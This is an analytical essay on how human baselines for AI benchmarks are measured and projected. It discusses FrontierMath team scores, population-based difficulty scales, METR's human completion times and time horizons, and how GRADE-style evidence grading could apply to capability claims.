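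Epoch AI suggests instead that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others in those tiers. This is plausible, because it chose them to require little background. We can't tell from one model's results whether this explanation or bad luck is right, but either would make the human projection less reliable, because it depends on the same three Tier 2 problems. If reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor as the model's, correcting for it would lower the projected 30% and 52% to about 15% and 27%. This correction assumes that the choice of problems helped people and the model equally, which may not hold because Epoch AI picked the problems to suit the human participants.

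Epoch AI reported the failed check and doubted that its adjustment was "really any good", yet its preferred range of 30–50% is essentially the adjusted one. A range that accounted for the failed check would have started at around 15% and included o4-mini's 19%.

The time limit, by contrast, lowers the baseline. A team of five had just under one person-hour per problem, while Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone. Specialists given a week would surely do much better, but their score would be a different baseline.

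The width of the range affected when AI could be said to have caught up with humans. Epoch AI expected models to clearly exceed the range by the end of 2025. GPT-5's single-try score of 29% was just below it. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50%, the top of the range, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five. If the competition problems were typical, about ten of the 23 had errors, and some teams may have lost credit for correct answers. Epoch AI could rescore the teams' answers where only the official answer was wrong, but not where the problem was faulty. Until someone rescores them, the 2025 projection applies to an older version of the test.

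Models have since scored far above the disputed range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, a set of research-level problems harder than any in the competition. That score is equivalent to missing one of the 41 private problems. It is high enough to conclude, without a precise human baseline, that GPT-6 Astra would beat teams like those at MIT under the same time limit.

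For some newer tests, the human score needs no projection. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, so the human baseline at that date was zero by definition.

### Scales based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues propose a much more ambitious projection, from the people who happened to take a test to everyone alive. They would place AI systems on 18 scales, for abilities such as logical reasoning and for several kinds of knowledge. Difficulty on each scale depends on how many people in the world could answer a question:

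$$L=-\log_B p,$$

where $p$ is the proportion who would succeed and $B$ sets the size of each step. With $B=10$, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in 100 is level 2, and one in 1,000 is level 3. A system that could reliably answer level 3 logic questions would be doing something that one person in a thousand can do, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use language models in place of human experts to estimate $p$. They give the model the question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The model then estimates what percentage of the world's population would succeed, allowing for differences in age,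 schooling, health and language, and for what people forget after leaving school.

To check these estimates, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. The true answer was known in these cases. They also measured how well the subgroup's rate would have done as an estimate without any adjustment:

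| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, language models | Correlation, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

The adjustment clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, only two of the five models had a smaller average error than the unadjusted figures, and all five were worse at identifying which questions were harder. The adjusted and unadjusted figures cover somewhat different cases, so the small differences in error mean little, but the drop in correlation is large.

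Even the good result on ICAR is weak evidence about the world's population, because each subgroup was part of the group whose score the model had to predict. Women made up 66% of the original ICAR sample, so their success rate largely determined the overall one. Most participants were students, and about three-quarters were in the United States. Extrapolating from them to the world's population requires assumptions about billions of people who are unlike anyone in the data.

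The language models also disagree about world rates. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates were 9 points away from the paper's reference rates on average, while the other four models' were 43 to 45 points away. The reference rates are presumably those observed in the sample, since nobody knows the true world rates. Even if the reference rates are wrong, DeepSeek's estimates must differ from each other model's by at least 34 points on average, so DeepSeek and the other models can't both be close to the true rates.

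Accuracy also depended on the country. Romero and colleagues divided the TIMSS countries into two clusters. The models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real rates in the cluster that includes the United States, England and Australia, but at only about 0.02 in the one that includes Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that the method fails predictably as cultural distance increases, and isn't just brittle. Most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where the method does best.

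Hard questions are another problem, because a small error in percentage points can be a large error on a logarithmic scale. If a model estimates that 1% of people could answer a question and the true figure is 0.1%, the estimate is off by only 0.9 percentage points, but it puts the question at level 2 instead of level 3. Such an error would barely affect a validation result that averages errors in percentage points, even though the scale would have to distinguish the strongest AI systems from the most capable people at its upper levels.

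The steps between levels were also very unequal. Experts' rubrics assigned questions to levels on the assumption that each step made success ten times rarer. When Romero and colleagues fitted the base $B$ to the estimated success rates, it ranged from 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes, to 1.3 for spatial reasoning. With a base of 1.3, going up five levels reduces the success rate only to about a third of what it was. For social cognition, higher-rated questions came out as easier, probably because the data contained few hard ones. Levels on different scales therefore aren't comparable until someone has corrected the steps, and some scales don't yet have enough data for that.

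A convincing validation would test the projection on people outside the source data. Researchers could choose questions at every level, record the language models' predictions, and then test random samples of adults in several countries, including places where few people finish school. The questions should be new, because published success rates for old PISA and TIMSS questions may be in the models' training data. The predictions should be more accurate than both the unadjusted rates and ordinary reweighting by age and education, and different language models should give similar predictions. The hardest levels would require very large samples, because if one person in 1,000 can answer a question, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about three who can.

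Even an accurate world baseline could mislead readers. Romero and colleagues point out that the whole population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so an AI system may reach "human level" more easily than it would against healthy, educated adults. They see the world population mainly as a fixed reference, like the metre, for comparing particular groups as well as AI systems. Burnell and colleagues would instead test a representative sample of adults with secondary education, which doesn't cover everyone but gives a baseline that researchers can measure directly.

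### When projecting is worth the risk

The best reason to project a baseline is that measuring it in full may be impractical. The FrontierMath competition took about 180 person-hours. If one specialist spent five hours on each of the 300 problems, the total would be 1,500 hours, and eight independent attempts at each would take 12,000. For broader tests, the problem is finding enough experts. Ten for each of MMLU's subjects would require 570 specialists, and Epoch AI struggled to find enough experts in mathematical analysis even in Boston.

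Some tasks, such as producing a pathogen, are too dangerous to give to people. To estimate how many biologists could complete such a task, evaluators may test harmless parts of it and combine the results. Combining them adds an assumption about how success at one stage relates to success at the others. If 60% of people succeed at each of five stages, about 8% would complete all five if success at each stage is independent of the others, and 60% would if the same people succeed every time. An evaluator who has no data on how the stages are related should report both figures. Expert panels that set risk thresholds face similar gaps in the evidence.

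A single projected number is reasonable if it comes with its margin of error and either the subset was random or the method has predicted known results well in similar cases. A range is better when the answer depends on a choice that the data can't settle, such as whether to compare a model with an average team or with everything that eight teams solved between them. Each end of the range should match a stated assumption. The range also has to allow for errors the method has made in checks. Epoch AI's range did not, since its lower end stayed at 30% even though the method had greatly overestimated o4-mini's score.

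A wide range still allows a clear comparison if the model's score falls well outside it. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues had given the expert score on MMLU as 85–94%, to allow for their guesses. GPT-3 would still have been far behind the experts, but Google could not have justified saying that Gemini Ultra had overtaken them.

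## Human completion times, measured and estimated

Some human baselines are times instead of scores. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. Its chart of these ratings is one of the best-known pieces of evidence on how fast AI is improving. METR timed people on most of its tasks but estimated the times for the rest, including nearly all of the longest ones.

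*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*. This is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model has a 50% chance of success. It isn't how long the model can work unaided, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How human times enter the fit

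The 2025 suite combined three sets of tasks. SWAA has 66 single steps that take a person up to half a minute, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

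For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that is equivalent to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the task's human time, $h$ the model's horizon and $\beta$ how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta=1$, the model would succeed on a third of four-hour tasks and two-thirds of one-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour.

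These percentages are averages over tasks of a given length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula depends only on the ratio of $t$ to $h$, so if every human time were 30% too long, every horizon would also be 30% too long, but horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that affected only the long tasks would change that rate.

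Kwa and colleagues set $t$ to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. They chose the geometric mean because it predicted models' success better. In a January 2026 reply to critics, METR estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

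RE-Bench gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, instead of timing how long they took to finish, so METR set the length of every task at eight hours. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Some of those people used AI tools, which may have raised that average.

### Which times METR measured

Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They report measured times for 148 of 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the other 21 (elsewhere they count 170 tasks). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of these, or about 66 tasks, use an expert's estimate of the human completion time.

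| | 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 169 | 228 |
| Estimated times | 21 (12%) | about 66 (29%) |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Estimated times among these | 8 (57%) | 26 (84%) |

The overall percentages include the 66 very short SWAA tasks, which makes the times look better measured than they are. Without those tasks, about 41% of the times in the 2026 suite are estimates.

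Even the five long tasks with measurements may not have true completion times. They are probably the RE-Bench tasks, since the 2026 suite contains exactly five of those and METR paid people for at most eight hours on a task. If so, METR didn't time anyone for more than a working day on any task in the suite.

METR's researchers estimate times from similar tasks and informal test runs. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a case in which nobody had completed the contributor's task under test conditions, so the main evidence was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had hired. Both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusts the tester's honesty but not the payment arrangement, and also noticed that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

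The contributor then removed all the estimated tasks and found, to their surprise, that the trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that models in early 2025 almost never solved those tasks. If a model fails a task every time, recording the task's length as 10 hours or 18 makes little difference to the fitted curve.

That reassurance has weakened as models have improved. By March 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and nearly all the human times for tasks of that length are estimates. METR's methods page now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of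 these have estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite.

### What to do with failed attempts

People failed about half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (272 of 558), and METR leaves failures out when it calculates a task's time. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and the third is still working when the test ends after eight. The geometric mean of the two successes is

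$$\sqrt{2\times4}\approx2.8\text{ hours}.$$

The third person would have needed at least eight hours, so including them gives at least

$$\sqrt[3]{2\times4\times8}=4\text{ hours}.$$

If the third person would have needed 27 hours, the mean would be six. Statisticians call the third person's time *censored* because they know only that it exceeds some value. Survival analysis can estimate a typical time from a mix of complete and censored times. If people's times vary as much as METR has found, the estimate for this example is about 4.7 hours.

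Someone who gives up after 20 minutes also provides a lower bound, but a weak one. Standard survival analysis assumes that people who quit would have needed about as long as those still working at that point. People often quit because they are stuck, so the estimate may still be too low.

The eight-hour limit makes the problem worse on long tasks. The HCAST contributor imagines one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. Both would have about the same recorded time, because almost everyone who succeeded would have finished within eight hours.

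Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failures out. Including them would have required many more attempts, to estimate how people's success on each task depends on time. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others seem to have been interrupted or bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

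These reasons justify excluding someone who abandoned the task, but not someone who worked for eight hours and ran out of time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes tasks look shorter and models therefore look weaker, especially on long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%, so a five-hour horizon would become about 6.4 to 7.4 hours.

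### How far off a recorded time can be

Human completion times would be uncertain even if everyone finished. In a March 2026 analysis, METR compared several people's times on the same tasks, and compared estimates with later measurements. METR concluded that 80% of times from single successful attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

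By these figures, an estimate gives about half as much information about a task's true length as one timed attempt. The geometric mean of three successful attempts would be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. But METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, and its estimates for tasks that nobody finished may be less accurate.

These errors tend to make the longest recorded times too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. For example, a task recorded at 20 hours could be a 10-hour task with an overestimated time or a 40-hour task with an underestimated one. The suite probably contains more tasks of around 10 hours than of around 40, so the overestimate is more likely.

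METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which capped every human time at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

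Correcting for noise lowers horizons by roughly as much as counting failures raises them, so the published figures may be closer to the truth than figures with only one of these corrections applied.

Published intervals for horizons treat the human times as exact. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170–729 minutes. That interval reflects only the choice of tasks and the variation between a model's attempts. Witkin objects to this in *Against the METR graph* and expects the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous. The uncertainty is enormous for many individual tasks, but random errors partly average out over a large suite. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these errors, the intervals widened by only 14%.

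Errors in the same direction don't average out. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

### Pay, skill and context

Witkin's main objection is that the human times are too long. METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mostly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50–100 an hour, so people earned more by working slowly. Witkin considers this the worst possible way to pay people in a study of how long they take.

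But METR also paid bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person received their full rate times the same average. For someone paid $80 an hour on a task that averages four hours, the speed bonus would be $320. Wasting an hour would earn them another $80, so it would pay only if it cut their chance of the speed bonus by less than 25 percentage points and they had no other paid task to move on to. METR's baseliners often had other tasks, so quitting too early was probably a bigger problem than working too slowly.

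The baseliners' skill could have made the times too short or too long. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the times. In its reply to critics, METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be even faster. The times therefore represent experienced contractors, not humans in general, and Witkin rightly complains that some of METR's publicity implied otherwise.

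Familiarity with the work can affect completion times far more than general skill does. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real problems from METR's code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors often had to learn about the tools before they could start.

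Witkin treats this as near-proof that METR's times are inflated, possibly by a lot. METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because its baseliners know much less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. But the comparison covers only four problems, and one contractor's solution was poor. HCAST tasks are also designed to need little background knowledge, so the difference should be smaller for them.

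Models succeeded on METR's own code about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. A maintainer who is five times as fast would finish the same task in 24 minutes. An employer deciding whether a model can replace an experienced employee needs the maintainer's time.

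### When bad times distort the trend

Supporters of METR's chart often say that the rate of growth matters more than any single horizon, and that errors in the human times hardly affect that rate. The second claim is true if the errors are similar at every task length. Witkin doubts that they are, because specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, progress is slower than the chart suggests.

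METR's own work includes a case where errors of this kind probably did distort a trend. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and people who reviewed them estimated how long each would take to fix. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on six of the problems:

| Reviewers' estimate | Time used for the estimate | Contractors' geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (4 problems) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
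| 1–4 hours (2 problems) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The reviewers had imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, which explains some of the difference. Contractors took more than eight times as long as estimated on the short tasks, but about as long as estimated on the longer ones. Weak models solve mainly short tasks, so the estimates understated their horizons and made later progress look faster. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

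METR argues that its main trend is less sensitive to errors in task times because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. If the times for the longest tasks were three times too long relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, the true doubling time would be about 14% longer than reported, or roughly 223 days instead of 196.

The recent trend covers a much narrower range. In the January 2026 results, horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of about 90. A threefold error over that range would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to about 173. In its reply to critics, METR concedes a similar point made by one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the long tasks have no measured times.

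ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but he couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate the rate of progress.

### Comparing models with people's own success rates

A 50% horizon uses people's completion times but not their success rates. Kwa and colleagues also fitted the same kind of curve to the baseliners' results and got a human horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay baseliners for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this estimate artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons related to pay.

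The two kinds of curve cross at the *human-relative horizon*, the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than people. This horizon is about four and a half hours for GPT-5 and 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5.

This absurd figure arises because the model's success falls with task length at almost the same rate as people's, so a small change in either curve can greatly shift the point where they cross. On the human curve, people have a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better incentives raised that to 50%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes.

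The model's results are the same in both calculations. Whether the model is more reliable than people on a full day's work depends on how often well-motivated people would succeed, and METR's data can't establish that rate. The ordinary 50% horizon avoids this problem because it doesn't include people's success rates. An eight-hour horizon therefore isn't evidence that a model is as reliable as a person on eight-hour tasks.

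### Where longer tasks are barely harder

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's human time makes the task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by reanalysing the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and let the increase in difficulty per doubling vary.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR-style curves on all 12 measures they used. It changed horizon estimates most for models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates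 fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Estimates for the strongest models barely changed.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how models' general ability on these tasks has grown than of how long a task, measured in human working time, they can complete.

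Their analysis assumes the human times are accurate, so it can't show whether the flat stretch comes from the tasks or from the timing. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5–15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that overhead varies between tasks, it could hide real differences in difficulty at these lengths. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR's 2026 suite has no tasks.

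### Predicting human times from models' results

Timing people is expensive. A METR researcher, replying to the HCAST contributor, put the cost of the human attempts for the 2025 paper at more than $150,000. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposes using models' results to predict how long people would take, as a cheaper way to fill in missing times.

They begin with a record of which models solved which tasks, drawn from METR's suite and four other benchmarks. A standard statistical model of test results then gives each AI model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$. It also gives each task a value $a$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

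$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues compare them with the human times for METR's tasks. They find that each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. A task three units harder than a typical 30-minute task should therefore take a person nearly six hours, even if nobody has tried it.

Difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, but predictions of human time from difficulty could still be far off because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours. If task lengths were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, about one prediction in five would be wrong by a factor of more than six. METR's own time estimates seem to be somewhat more accurate.

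The method did well on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that people had solved in competitions. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded human time. However, that time was how long the first solver took, not a typical participant. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions agreed with reviewers' estimates better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. This is weaker support because METR found that the reviewers' estimates were far too short for easy tasks.

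People can test human times predicted from model results by attempting the tasks, so the predictions aren't circular in themselves. They become circular if evaluators use them to compare models with people. BRIDGE assumes that tasks that are equally hard for models take people equally long, so evaluators can't use its predicted times to find kinds of task on which models are unusually strong or weak.

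For example, METR has found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A model with a two-hour software horizon would therefore succeed about half the time on visual tasks that take people only one to three minutes. BRIDGE, calibrated on software, would estimate from that success rate that the visual tasks take people about two hours, so the results would hide the model's weakness. They would also hide an unusual strength, because BRIDGE would label tasks that take people all day as short.

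Liu and colleagues also find that horizons double about every six months. They present this as independent validation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent. They calibrated their method on METR's human times, including the estimated ones, so any errors in those times would carry over into their results. They also justify the link between difficulty and time partly by assuming that METR's horizons grow exponentially. But the calibration does not use the models' release dates, and many of the results come from other benchmarks. The agreement is therefore some evidence that progress has been exponential, but very little evidence that the horizons' lengths in hours are correct.

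BRIDGE is also least useful for the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues dropped the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because they couldn't estimate their difficulty reliably. Human times are most often missing for long tasks, which models are also least likely to have solved.

METR could instead time more people. If the 26 long tasks with estimated times take about 12 hours each and half of all attempts succeed, getting three successes per task would take around 1,900 hours of work. That is less than the 2,529 hours used for the 2025 paper, but METR would have to let people continue past eight hours and pay them enough to finish.

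## Grading the strength of evidence for a capability claim

An evidence grade is an ordered rating, such as high, moderate or low, of how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. It is meant for people who have to act on a claim without checking it themselves. For example, a hospital manager may read that one model outperforms radiologists and that another outperforms pathologists. If the first claim rests on tests of 300 radiologists and the second on someone's guess, one-word grades can show the manager this difference.

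No accepted scale exists for grading human baselines. Medicine has one, called GRADE, for evidence about the effects of treatments, and AI researchers have proposed several for related purposes, such as judging how well a benchmark is designed. Parts of each can be adapted to human baselines.

### Why the grade belongs to the claim

The same set of studies can support one claim well and another poorly. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless deep-vein clots gets a high grade, and the evidence on clots in surface veins gets a moderate grade. The evidence on swelling gets a low grade because the researchers measured it on an unvalidated scale and without blinding.

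Even for a single outcome, the grade depends on how much someone claims. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 6 to 52. A claim that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 gets a lower grade than a claim of at least 5, because part of the interval is below 10 but all of it is above 5.

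Likewise, the results from SimpleBench's nine participants are good evidence that people beat o1-preview on the test but very weak evidence that people beat Claude Fable. A single grade for the benchmark, or for the paper that introduced it, would be wrong for at least one of these claims.

### How GRADE works

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. Without randomisation, the people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health, and statistical adjustment may not account for all of these differences.

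Reviewers then consider five possible problems. They take off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

*Risk of bias* covers flaws in how researchers ran a study that could push its result in one direction. For example, doctors who know which patients received a new drug may give those patients extra care. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Core GRADE 4* that a risk of bias doesn't always produce bias. If flawed and sound studies agree, and the sound ones supply a good share of the evidence, reviewers use all of them and don't lower their rating of the evidence.

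The direction of the possible bias matters too. In trials that added primaquine to malaria treatment, clinicians knew who was taking the drug and would have been quick to blame it for symptoms, yet the trials found no increase in side effects. Unbiased trials would probably have made primaquine look even safer, so the reviewers were right not to lower the grade.

*Inconsistency* means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. *Indirectness* means that the people, treatment, comparison or outcome studied differ from those in the claim. *Imprecision* means that the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be on the other side of the threshold. If the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, reviewers usually lower the rating by two levels.

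*Publication bias* arises when unfavourable studies go unpublished. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and researchers left 22 of those unpublished and published 11 as positive. A reader of the published trials alone would have seen 48 apparent successes out of 51, while the agency counted 38 out of 74.

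*Potential benefits of music-based therapies on rehabilitation outcomes* describes the method and explains that only imprecision concerns random error. The other four problems concern systematic error, which a larger sample doesn't fix.

### The same faults in human baselines

Each of the five problems has a counterpart in comparisons between people and models:

| GRADE problem | Fault in a human baseline | Example |
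|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The testing or scoring favours one side | People couldn't zoom in on the small details in V* |
| Inconsistency | Human scores on the same test differ for no known reason | People scored 95.7% on MMVP in one study and 82.5% in another |
| Indirectness | The people, items or skill differ from those in the claim | Bar candidates who had mostly failed before stand in for all candidates |
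| Imprecision | Too few people or questions | Nine people took SimpleBench |
| Publication bias | Evaluators publish only the comparisons that suit them | A developer leaves out the tests on which people beat its model (hypothetical) |

Choosing the most convenient of several human scores for one test is a slightly different problem. GRADE treats a choice among results within a study as risk of bias, so if a company picked the lowest of the six human scores for ARC-AGI-2, its evidence would be rated one level lower on that ground.

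Inconsistency is hard to assess because most benchmarks have only one human study, so there is no other result to compare it with. A benchmark with two conflicting baselines may therefore lose a level for inconsistency, while a benchmark with one poor baseline keeps it. With only one study, a grader can record inconsistency as "not assessable" instead of "none", so that the lack of a second study doesn't count in the benchmark's favor.

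GRADE's starting levels are the hardest part to adapt. The closest medical parallel to a reused baseline is a trial in which everyone receives the new treatment and researchers compare them with patients from earlier studies. Guyatt and colleagues consider such comparisons almost always at high risk of bias. Doctors can't treat the earlier patients alongside the new ones, but evaluators can often run a new model on exactly the questions that earlier participants answered. If every reused baseline started at a lower level, evaluators who did this would get no credit for it.

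A few claims need no comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had colonoscopies gives high-certainty evidence on how often the procedure perforates the bowel, because other people almost never have a perforation in a given month. Similarly, claims about solving unsolved mathematics problems need no human comparison group, because the human score is zero by definition.

### Three schemes from AI research

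*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores the quality of AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, one of which is whether the benchmark includes a human performance level. A benchmark earns 15 points if its makers state human performance and explain how they obtained the figure, 10 if they state it without an explanation, 5 if they only mention the subject, and 0 if they neither give a figure nor explain its absence. The criterion doesn't apply to tasks that people can't do. At least two of the researchers score each benchmark separately and then agree on a final score.

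This scale grades how well a team discloses its human baseline. A team that tested three friends and said so would qualify for 15 points, and a team that described nothing would get 10 even if it had tested 500 specialists. The criterion also has little effect on a benchmark's overall score, because it is one of 14 that Reuel and colleagues average for the design stage. A benchmark with full marks on the other 13 and zero for human performance would average 13.9, well above the 10 they consider reasonably good.

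Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes a seven-level ladder, L0 to L6, for grading support, which links the wording of a claim to the evidence it requires. At L0, a researcher may say only that an AI system proposed a possibility. L2 allows the claim that an idea has support "in the present experimental system", and L3 requires independent data or an independent experiment. L5 covers regularities that hold across several settings, and L6 covers practical uses. Li intends each field to fill in the ladder with its own standards. The ladder is a conceptual proposal, and Li did not test whether different people would place a claim on the same level.

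For human baselines, L2 would correspond to "exceeded these 15 experts under this protocol". L3 would require another team to get the same result with different experts. L4 concerns causes and has no obvious counterpart. L5 would correspond to "exceeds experts in this field", within stated limits, and a claim that the model can do the experts' job would be at L6.

*AgentStripes* separates how good something is from how anyone knows. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, assess released versions of AI agents on 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent waits for approval before taking consequential actions. They rate each capability from 0 to 3 and record the strength of the evidence separately. The location of the evidence determines its level:

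| Level | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess the capability |
| E1 | Documentation |
| E2 | Code or configuration |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, after integrity checks |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can run |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor |

A similar scale for baselines could run from a sentence in a paper, through released answers and instructions, to a repeat of the human study by an independent team. Graders would rarely disagree about the level, since it depends on where they found the evidence. But this scale measures how well someone has verified a baseline, which is closer to disclosure than to support for the capability claim, because an independent team could repeat a study perfectly and still test the wrong people.

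In AgentStripes, an agent's overall level falls if the evidence shows that it lacks a safeguard. If the assessors couldn't check, they report a range that covers both possibilities. Similarly, when a paper doesn't say who took a test, grading the evidence as a range such as "low to moderate" would be more accurate than assuming that the participants were unsuitable.

### Three claims graded

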